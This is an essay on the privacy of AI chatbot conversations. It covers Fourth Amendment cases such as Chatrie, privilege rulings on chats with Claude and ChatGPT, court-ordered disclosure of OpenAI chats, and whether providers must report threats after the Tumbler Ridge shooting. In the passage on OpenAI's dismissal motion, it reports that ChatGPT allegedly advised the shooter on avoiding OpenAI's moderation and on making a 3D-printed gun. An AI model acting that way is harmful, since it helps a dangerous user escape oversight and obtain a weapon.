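A critic could object that contextual integrity has no settled norms to apply here, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and people have had little time to decide who may see a conversation with a machine. Borrowing norms from an older setting does not obviously help, because the choice of setting can decide the answer. A counsellor must keep a drinker's relapse secret, a friend may let it slip, and search engines have long shown ads beside questions about drinking. Norms also tend to follow practice, so companies could abolish privacy gradually even if they could not do so by announcement. If every large provider trains on chats by default, users may come to regard this as normal, and it would then seem acceptable under the theory.

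Nissenbaum can answer this objection because her theory does not treat custom as final. She also considers whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it. The woman gets useful advice only if she is honest about how much she drank. If she thinks her answer will affect the ads she sees, she has a reason to leave it out, which would make the advice worse. This counts against using her answers for advertising, even if every provider does it and every user knows.

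The survey gives the reply limited support. Respondents broadly agreed on the value of familiar safeguards, although the technology was only a few years old. But contextual integrity suggests that they would rate advertising as less appropriate than research, and they did not. Either the averages hid the difference or many users do not reason in the way the theory describes. It is therefore safer to use contextual integrity to argue about which information flows are proper than to claim that its conclusions reflect what users already think.

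The theory also gives a less definite answer on safety review than on advertising. Fear of a reviewer may make the woman less honest, just as fear of advertising might, but the review could also save her life. The theory identifies both considerations but doesn't settle how much weight each deserves. That depends partly on how often a particular service's software flags people who are in no danger and how often a review leads to help.

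## What courts say users give up by telling a provider

If a woman tells a chatbot that she has started drinking again, and staff at the company that runs it can open the chat, her drinking is not a secret from the company. It may still be a secret from the police, her husband's divorce lawyer and a newspaper that is suing the company.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment may require the police to get a warrant for her chats. If someone wants them as evidence in a lawsuit, her best protection may be a privilege, which is a right to withhold certain communications even when they are relevant. Neither rule stops the provider from reading what she wrote.

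### Bank records and dialled numbers

The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Court reasoned that he took the risk that the bank would tell the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials.

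This argument relies on an ambiguity in "expect" that also weakens arguments from notice. A customer may well predict that a bank will hand over records without agreeing that it should. Applied without limits, the doctrine would also leave nearly everything people store online open to the police, which is why the judges in *Warshak* refused to apply it to email.

The Supreme Court set its own limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because they revealed almost everywhere he had gone, including private homes and doctors' offices, and because he had not shared them in any ordinary sense. A phone creates the records automatically, and people can hardly live without one. The justices did not say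 whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

### The Chatrie decision

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras had recorded him beforehand, apparently talking on a phone. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time.

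The warrant covered Google's Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google provided their movements over two hours, both inside and outside that area. Google then identified three of the nine, including Okello Chatrie, whom the government charged with the robbery.

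In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the government argued that the police had not needed their warrant, because looking at two hours of location data was not a search. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument on June 29 by a vote of 6 to 3. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, held that the police conduct a search whenever they obtain someone's phone location records from a technology company, however short the period. The majority left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

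Kagan described Location History as a personal journal. People used it to remember a restaurant or see how far they had walked, and they could edit it. She wrote that it resembled emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even though Google stores them on its servers.

The government replied that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on, as only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google's prompt did not tell them how often it would record their location or that the police might get the results. She added that almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, requires some similar choice. She concluded that users had "not truly shared" the data, because people who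 share something normally want the recipient to look at it or use it, whereas Google received the data simply because people were using their phones.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the majority's method. He would drop both the third-party doctrine and the test of reasonable expectations, and ask instead whether the police had searched the "papers" or "effects" that the Fourth Amendment mentions. He thought the location data was Chatrie's property even though Google held it, just as a car still belongs to an owner who hands the keys to a valet. Google's terms called the data the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it.

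Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He argued that Google, like the bank in *Miller*, was not a neutral custodian, because it could use the data to sell advertising. He imagined a travel agency that advises a customer on road trips and keeps a record of them for its own business. He wrote that, until at least the late 19th century, the customer could not have raised a Fourth Amendment objection to a grand jury's demand for that record.

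Alito also complained that the majority had not explained how to tell which records are protected. Card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a gift to a church, yet bank records remain unprotected under *Miller*. He asked what would happen to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. The complaint is fair, and prompts are harder to classify than any of his examples.

### Whether users "truly share" a prompt

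The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) reported that federal courts did not seem to have ruled on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie* did not settle this, because its holding concerns location. But in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, the law firm WilmerHale expects courts to protect other cloud data when users treat it as their own or it reveals a great deal about them. Many chat histories meet both conditions.

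Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test. A court would ask whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether people shared it so that the company could control and use it. Prompts about illness, debt or marriage easily satisfy the first part. The second is harder, because a ChatGPT user does want OpenAI's model to use the text. A prosecutor could therefore compare a prompt to a cheque, which a bank has to read to pay it.

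However, Kagan cannot have meant that users share data whenever they want it processed. Location History users also wanted Google to process their movements, so that it could recommend places and warn them about their commute. Gmail users want Google to search their mail. In both cases, users want the company's computers to do something for them with the data, but they aren't hoping the company will take an interest in it.

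This reply doesn't fully explain *Miller*, because people also write cheques for their own purposes. A better distinction is that a cheque records a payment, while a prompt can contain the worry behind the payment. Protection would then depend mainly on how revealing prompts are, and some reveal nothing. But Kagan refused to make the Fourth Amendment depend on what a particular search turns up. If courts follow her, a prompt asking for a pancake recipe should get the same protection as one containing a confession.

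A provider's use of chats for training or advertising should not defeat this constitutional protection either. Google used Location History to improve its apps and target ads, and the majority still protected it. The California appeals court took the opposite approach to the Stored Communications Act in the Snap case, holding that the companies' business use of messages removed the Act's protection. A user could therefore lose protection under the Act but still have it under the Constitution.

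Gorsuch's approach would probably protect a saved chat, which the user can delete. It is less clear whether it would protect a safety score that a provider's classifier attached to the account. Alito argued that even if Chatrie owned his location files, he did not own the facts in them, and that the police had received only a spreadsheet that Google made from the files. By the same reasoning, the police could ask OpenAI whether someone had asked about poisons, without requesting the conversation itself. The majority's approach is better for users, because the police would learn the same private fact whether they got the conversation or only the answer.

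Investigators already seek warrants for prompts. Roth and Wexler (2026) cite *United States v. Kim*, in which federal prosecutors defended a warrant ordering OpenAI to produce a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. But a warrant protects other users only if it is narrow. When agents used prompts to find an unknown suspect in the child abuse investigation, one prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, which few people can have typed. A warrant for everyone who asked how to treat a burn could expose thousands of patients and parents. *Chatrie* left open how precise such "reverse" searches must be.

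Courts may not police such searches closely. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, points out that judges usually rule on a search after it has produced evidence against the defendant. Even when they find the search unlawful, they often admit the evidence because the police relied on a warrant in good faith, and Lopez expects Chatrie's conviction to stand for that reason. Google objected that about 3,000 geofence warrants signed by judges were too broad, and the police did not pursue 2,500 of them. Users' privacy from the government thus depended partly on Google's willingness to object. In July 2025, Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

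### Telling Claude about a criminal case

Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later gave the reports to his lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

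Because the agents took the documents from Heppner's home and not from Anthropic, and his lawyers did not challenge the warrant, a ruling like *Chatrie* would not have helped him. He needed a privilege. The attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling by a federal trial judge in New York, gave three reasons why it did not apply:

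- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The exchanges were not confidential, because Heppner had told a third party. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and to disclose data to others, including government authorities.
- Heppner was not using Claude to get legal advice from his lawyers, who had not asked him to use it, and Claude itself disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff thought this point was closer.

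Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had given up the privilege in that as well.

The first reason was enough to decide the case, but the second affects far more people and is weaker. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* argues that a privacy policy tells users what a company may do but is poor evidence that they meant to give up confidentiality. Every company must obey a valid court order, so a policy that states this should not count against the user. Email and cloud storage companies reserve similar rights, yet lawyers use them every day to send and store clients' secrets. A Lawfare article makes the same comparison and adds that lawyers keep the privilege if the storage company has taken reasonable steps to protect the files.

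The Bar Association concedes that the comparison may be inexact because a chatbot, unlike a storage service, engages with the substance of what people write. But this difference in what the software does with the text doesn't show that an opponent is more likely to see it.

### Why Warner's chats were safe

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, federal Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected another litigant's AI chats. The plaintiff in *Warner v. Gilbarco* was suing for employment discrimination and representing herself. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she answered that she had used ChatGPT only to help with drafting and that they "cannot discover what I think". Patti agreed, writing that AI programs "are tools, not persons", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal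 Courts Reach Different Outcomes*.

The two rulings mostly concern different protections, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications, so a client can lose it by sharing them with any outsider. Patti applied the work-product rule, which keeps material prepared for a lawsuit from the other side. People generally lose that protection only if they show the material to their opponent or make it likely that the opponent will see it, and typing it into ChatGPT does neither. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not rule on attorney-client privilege.

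Heppner also claimed work-product protection and lost. Rakoff held that the rule exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not written or requested the reports. Warner had no lawyer, so the thinking was her own. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* concludes that the judges applied the same principles to different facts.

The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a party's lawyer, and Rakoff openly disagreed with an earlier decision that had protected a litigant's documents without requiring a lawyer's direction. He also treated using Claude as telling Anthropic something, whereas Patti saw ChatGPT as closer to a word processor, even if its administrators were "somewhere in the background".

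A third judge, Magistrate Judge Maritza Braswell, drew on both views in *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March 2026. She protected the AI-assisted work of another litigant without a lawyer. According to the New York City Bar Association, she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality, and plainly thought they had not. But she also restricted the parties from entering confidential case documents into AI services whose contracts do not forbid training and disclosure. A provider's terms can therefore affect what users may safely enter, even if accepting them does not forfeit the confidentiality of everything already entered.

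Nobody in these cases had used a business account at a lawyer's request. Rakoff suggested that if someone had, Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant can when helping a lawyer understand a client's finances.

### The 20 million conversations

Heppner and Warner were parties to their cases, but in the copyright lawsuits that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, the court dealt with the chats of people who had nothing to do with the dispute and mostly did not know about it.

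The order to keep deleted chats came first, on May 13, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang observed that OpenAI had still not said whether, without a court order, it would preserve chats that users had asked it to delete. The news organisations wanted these chats as possible evidence, so she ordered OpenAI to keep them.

The parties next disputed how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations asked for 120 million. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

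OpenAI appealed to the trial judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the sample contained a great deal of private and even legally privileged information about people with no stake in the case. Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He reasoned that even chats that did not reproduce a news article were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' work, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence. He thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI had kept, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and an existing court order limited who could see the material. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that he found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

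OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a securities case in which an appeals court was concerned about the privacy of people on wiretapped phone calls. Stein responded that those calls were recorded secretly, whereas ChatGPT users had disclosed their chats voluntarily. He added that the wiretaps might have been illegal, while nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep its users' chats.

Users chose to send their chats to OpenAI, which is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI had eavesdropped on them. But the users' problem was that the New York Times's experts would now read what they wrote. Voluntary disclosure to one company is not voluntary disclosure to its opponents in court. The safeguards have to justify that second disclosure, and removing names is the least reliable of them. OpenAI's memorandum cited a law review article on the failure of anonymisation, and a chat about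 a rare illness and a small employer may identify its author without a name.

Stein seems to have given users' privacy some weight. The National Law Review reports that the court called their interests "sincere", and he relied on safeguards to protect them. Six weeks later, Rakoff cited Stein's order to support the idea that AI users have no "substantial privacy interests" in chats they have voluntarily disclosed. That is a broader claim than a finding that their interests are weaker than those of people on a tapped line.

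*Chatrie* came almost six months after Stein's ruling and does not overturn it, because the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not a newspaper's request for evidence in a civil case. A detective might therefore need a warrant for a chat that a copyright lawyer could get through such a request, with the user's name removed. The dispute also depended on OpenAI having kept so many chats, since a provider can't produce chats it hasn't stored.

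### A privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed that the law protect conversations with AI as it protects those with a doctor or a lawyer. Conversations with a lawyer are protected because a client who fears that the lawyer may have to testify will leave out damaging facts and get worse advice. The case for extending that protection is that the same applies to someone who asks a chatbot about an arrest or an addiction, especially if they cannot afford a professional.

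In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins (2025) accepts that people turn to AI when shame or cost keeps them from human help, and that a privilege might make them more candid, but still rejects this argument. In a passage that Rakoff quoted, Robbins argues that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". A client has that relationship with a lawyer, a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot has no licence that could be revoked, and its provider may train on what a user confides or use it to choose ads, which a lawyer could not do with a client's secrets.

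The objection is sound if a privilege is the only protection. Altman's proposal would keep users' chats from prosecutors and opposing lawyers while leaving OpenAI free to use them. It would also help OpenAI in its own lawsuits, where it has had to hand over chats as evidence. Any such privilege should belong to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so that someone suing OpenAI over bad advice could still produce the conversation.

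A service need not be a human profession to carry duties of secrecy. State legislatures imposed them on telegraph clerks, who had no professional training in keeping confidences and no relationship with the customer beyond the sale. A legislature could likewise offer a privilege only to services that accept a professional's restrictions, including a ban on model training and advertising. Christakis's "Sealed Mode" would already meet several of those conditions. A duty of secrecy does not by itself create a privilege, since courts could still demand the messages that telegraph clerks had to keep secret.

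The scope of a chatbot privilege would be a harder problem. Attorney-client privilege covers a client's requests for legal advice but not their chat about football. People use one chatbot for legal trouble, recipes and spreadsheets, often in the same conversation. A privilege for all of it would deprive courts of evidence that no existing rule shields. In the prosecution over the Palisades Fire in California, for example, the government alleges that the defendant asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire, according to the Congressional Research Service. That question would probably have been privileged if he had asked a lawyer in order to get advice, but not if he had typed it into a search engine.

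A narrower change would avoid much of this difficulty. The lawyer Robert Ward suggests treating AI as an outsider whose help is "essential to and in furtherance" of a communication that is already privileged, so that using it does not destroy the protection. An interpreter who sits in on a meeting between lawyer and client already has this status. The change would protect a client who uses a chatbot to translate a lawyer's letter or organise notes for the next meeting, but not someone who turns to a chatbot because they have no lawyer.

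## Whether a provider must report danger

A court order forces a provider to hand over chats that someone else has requested. A provider can also discover a danger that nobody else knows about, and must then decide whether to call the police.

The three analogies suggest different answers, mainly because a postal carrier, an email host and a support agent know different amounts about what their users say. A carrier that delivers a threat in a sealed letter does not know about it and has nothing to report. An email host in the United States must report the child abuse images it finds and may disclose messages in an emergency, but no general rule requires it to report a customer who is planning a crime. If a support agent hears a caller threaten to shoot someone, most people would expect the agent to tell the police.

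That expectation is mostly moral. Under American common law, people generally have no duty to warn a stranger about a danger they did not create, even when a phone call would be enough. The law makes exceptions for some relationships and businesses. Therapists and banks are useful examples because both learn private things in their work and must sometimes act on them.

### Therapists and banks

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They did, but soon let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that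 October.

Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also applies if the therapist should have recognised the danger by professional standards. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the potential victim, call the police or take other steps. The defendants argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in them. The court accepted that prediction is hard and required only the care a reasonable therapist would take. It put the potential victim's safety above the patient's confidentiality.

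California later narrowed the duty. In 1980, the same court found that a county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood before it released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there. The boy killed a child there after his release. In 1985, the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Banks have a broader duty. An American bank must tell the Treasury about transactions of $5,000 or more that it suspects involve a crime, and it may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over its reports but punishes it for failing to file them, so a bank that is unsure has good reason to file. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the typical bank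 heard back from law enforcement about roughly 4% of its reports. Some of the rest may have been useful later, since investigators can search them.

Users tell an AI provider the kinds of things patients tell a therapist, but the provider has as many customers as a very large bank and knows them no better than the bank does. A reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript, while Poddar's psychologist had met him and could judge his manner as well as his words.

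### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant, five students aged 12 and 13, and herself at her former school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) gives this account from the police.

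OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Employees discussed whether to call the police, but the company concluded that her chats did not meet its threshold for doing so and told nobody.

OpenAI described its threshold publicly that August. When its software detects that a user is planning to hurt other people, a small team reviews the conversation. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring people who seemed likely to harm only themselves, because it wanted to respect their privacy.

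An imminence test suits an emergency, such as a man who writes that he is driving to his brother's house with a gun. It works badly for someone who becomes dangerous over many months, as a future school shooter might. California's rule for therapists does not require imminence, but it does require an identifiable victim, so it could also miss a future school shooter who fantasises about shootings without naming anyone.

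Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after her account was banned, as both sides in the later lawsuits discuss how it answered her that autumn. A ban protects the company's service, but it does little to protect anyone else if the user can open another account or switch to another chatbot.

After the attack, Canadian officials met with OpenAI. The blogger arcanistzed notes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the company later told the government it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police. It could do this without anyone's approval, as it had when it set the earlier threshold.

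### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI in California. Teachers, students and a principal joined them on September 2, alleging that the company had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims in all. The province of British Columbia sued on September 21. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, it alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

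British Columbia says that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether a call would have done so depends on how officers would have responded in June 2025 to someone who had described violence but not yet committed any. Poddar's psychologist did call the police, and they released him.

Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In a motion that became public on December 7, the company also denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. The company said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800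 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The magazine Mother Jones, however, had reported that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and making a 3D-printed gun.

The figure of 1,800 refusals helps OpenAI against the claim that its product assisted her, but it helps less on the duty to warn, because it means that OpenAI's own system repeatedly treated her requests as unacceptable. A refusal does not prove that an employee saw the request, but a company that counts refusals could notice when one person has that many.

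OpenAI had also tried to keep the chats out of the public record, citing privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed only narrow redactions, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI cited the Act although courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. If it does, the company may have had trouble fitting the June 2025 chats into its emergency exception.

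### The arrest in Florida

Anthropic appears to have made the opposite choice in a case that autumn. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a local news outlet's account of the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right then. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day.

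According to the report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers judged them serious enough to tell the police. Deputies arrested the woman at her home, and she was charged with making written threats of violence, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The accounts date from early October and do not report a conviction.

The detail that she used Claude as a "diary" comes from the sheriff, Carmine Marceno, who told a television station that she had said so. Anthropic did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reported on October 5 that the company had not confirmed the case. Anthropic's help pages confirm only the general practice, which is that the company may give information to the authorities without a legal demand if it believes this could prevent imminent death or physical harm.

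If the report describes the messages accurately, they met a strict test for reporting because they named a target, mentioned a weapon and announced an attack. A reviewer could not know whether she meant it, but staying silent would have risked the lives of the people in the building if she did.

Anthropic could have been right to call the police even if she is innocent, because reviewers have to act on a risk without the proof a jury needs. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person see them. Someone who writes the same words in a paper notebook, or to a model running on a laptop, hasn't sent them to anyone. Prosecutors may therefore have to rely on Anthropic's monitoring to show that anyone could see what she wrote. The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that a person can be convicted for a threat only if they at least consciously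 disregarded the risk that others would take it as one. If she really thought of Claude as a diary, she has a plausible defence on that point.

### Arguments for and against a duty

Supporters of a legal duty to report can point out that only the company could have warned Tumbler Ridge about the chats, because no one else received them. They can also argue that reporting is a small burden for the company compared with the deaths that could follow if it stays silent.

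They can add that leaving the choice to companies has not protected users' privacy very well. OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's chats and argued about them, so her chats were no longer private from the company. The company then decided in private whether to report her, and a company making that choice might consider its own reputation. If British Columbia's allegation is true, the people trained to assess threats wanted to report one and their managers stopped them. A legal duty would have settled the disagreement in favour of the safety team.

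Michael Geist and Robert Diab, two Canadian law professors, have warned against this, arguing that reviewers lack context, companies would report too many people, and users would lose trust.

A reviewer who reads a description of a school shooting may not know whether the user is writing a novel, reliving something that happened to them or planning an attack. The police may have some of the missing facts, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether a teacher has already raised concerns. The lack of context is a good reason for reviewers to be cautious in their conclusions, but it can also be a reason to tell someone who knows more. However, officers can usually find out the rest only by visiting or questioning the person, and a visit from armed police can go badly when someone is already in distress.

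Companies over-report when they are penalized only for failing to report, as banks are. A company that faces a lawsuit whenever it fails to report a user who goes on to kill someone, but no consequences for a wrong report, will send the police nearly everything.

The argument about trust is that people who fear a report will stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, and so won't see advice to get help. They may also turn to models that run on their own computers, where nobody will notice a threat. The defendants in *Tarasoff* made the same prediction about therapy, and there is some evidence for it. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. The result is suggestive at best for chatbots. Few killers see a therapist beforehand, so the effect seems too large to be explained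 by patients keeping quiet or avoiding therapy. Chatbot users may also be less aware of the reporting rules than patients whose therapists have explained them.

### How many reports would be wrong

Real threats are rare, which makes even an accurate classifier wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them will try to seriously hurt someone this year. Its software flags 90% of those 100 people. It also flags 0.1% of everyone else by mistake. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar for any rare danger:

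- Dangerous users flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Harmless users flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 100,090 ≈ 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100

A company that sent every flag to the police would therefore report about 1,100 people for each dangerous one. No police force could investigate them all properly, and officers could easily miss the 90 real threats.

Human review makes the reports much more accurate. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real threats that reach them and clear 99% of the harmless users. The company then reports 81 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 1 report in 13 is correct. At five minutes per chat, the reviews would take about 8,300 hours a year, or four to five full-time employees, which a large provider can easily afford.

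The company could also raise the score at which its software flags a chat. Suppose this reduces false alarms to 0.01%, but the software then catches only 60% of real threats.

| Arrangement | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | about 100,000 | 10 |
| Software, then human review | 81 | about 1,000 | 19 |
| Stricter software, then human review | 54 | about 100 | 46 |

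Moving from the last arrangement to the middle one catches 27 more dangerous people and sends the police after about 900 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police do when they arrive and how many of the 27 they could stop. Employees would also read the chats of 100,000 harmless users instead of 10,000.

Reviewers would probably clear fewer than the assumed 99% of harmless users. They read the same words that misled the software, so convincing fiction may mislead them too. Their accuracy would also depend on the law. If reviewers know that their employer will be sued for clearing the wrong person, they might clear only 90% of the harmless users, and the company would then report 10,000 of them.

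The calculation also treats each user as either dangerous or harmless, but some people don't yet fit either category. Van Rootselaar may not have decided on anything in June 2025. A report then would have been a request for someone to check on her, which requires a different response from a report of a threat to attack a building that night. A company that can only call the police or do nothing will handle such cases badly.

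### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced its Safe Social Media Act four months after the Tumbler Ridge shootings. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has cited the shootings in defending the bill, but it would not have required OpenAI to call the police.

*Bill C-34* (2026), as introduced in the House of Commons of Canada on June 10, would require a regulated chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service with a human available. An interruption is more forceful than the recommendations that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar. A person at a crisis service might have got through to her when a chatbot did not, but she could still have closed the chat window.

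The bill's only rules on notifying the police are disclosure rules. Each company would have to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances, to protect investigations. Outsiders could compare companies' thresholds and totals, which they cannot do now, but they could not work out how many reports were mistaken, because the bill does not require companies to disclose that number.

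The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that these clauses will encourage companies to report users. The police might then receive private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This worry is reasonable, since no company would want to have disclosed that it made no reports just before a massacre. But some companies already report users, and without the bill, outsiders can't tell how often.

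The government could also go further without returning to Parliament. The bill would let it make regulations requiring additional measures when a user expresses an intention to kill, and a regulation might well require providers to call the police. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations. A duty to report users to the police deserves a public debate and a vote, especially as the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

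The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee. On December 5, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass.

### Whether monitoring creates a duty to act

The plaintiffs' case against OpenAI is much stronger because its employees read Van Rootselaar's chats. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in another lawsuit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning. It can hardly say that it knew nothing about Van Rootselaar, so a company might conclude that it would be safer to read fewer chats.

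American law has no general rule that anyone who monitors must act on what they find. In many states, someone who takes on a task that protects other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, but only if the carelessness increased the danger, someone relied on the protection, or the person had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victims. A volunteer lifeguard may be liable because swimmers rely on the lifeguard when they go into the water. It is hard to argue that anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI's safety team, or that banning an account made its owner more dangerous.

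*Tarasoff* instead bases the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI's relationship with a user is similar enough. They can point out that people confide in ChatGPT and that OpenAI can end their access. OpenAI can answer that it never agreed to treat anyone and that no reviewer ever spoke to Van Rootselaar. Monitoring still matters under this theory as evidence that the company recognised the danger, but it does not create the duty.

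Even so, a rule that applies only to what employees know would reward a company for keeping them ignorant. The company could have its software refuse dangerous requests without ever passing them to an employee. Congress removed a similar incentive for online services when it passed Section 230 after the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling against Prodigy.

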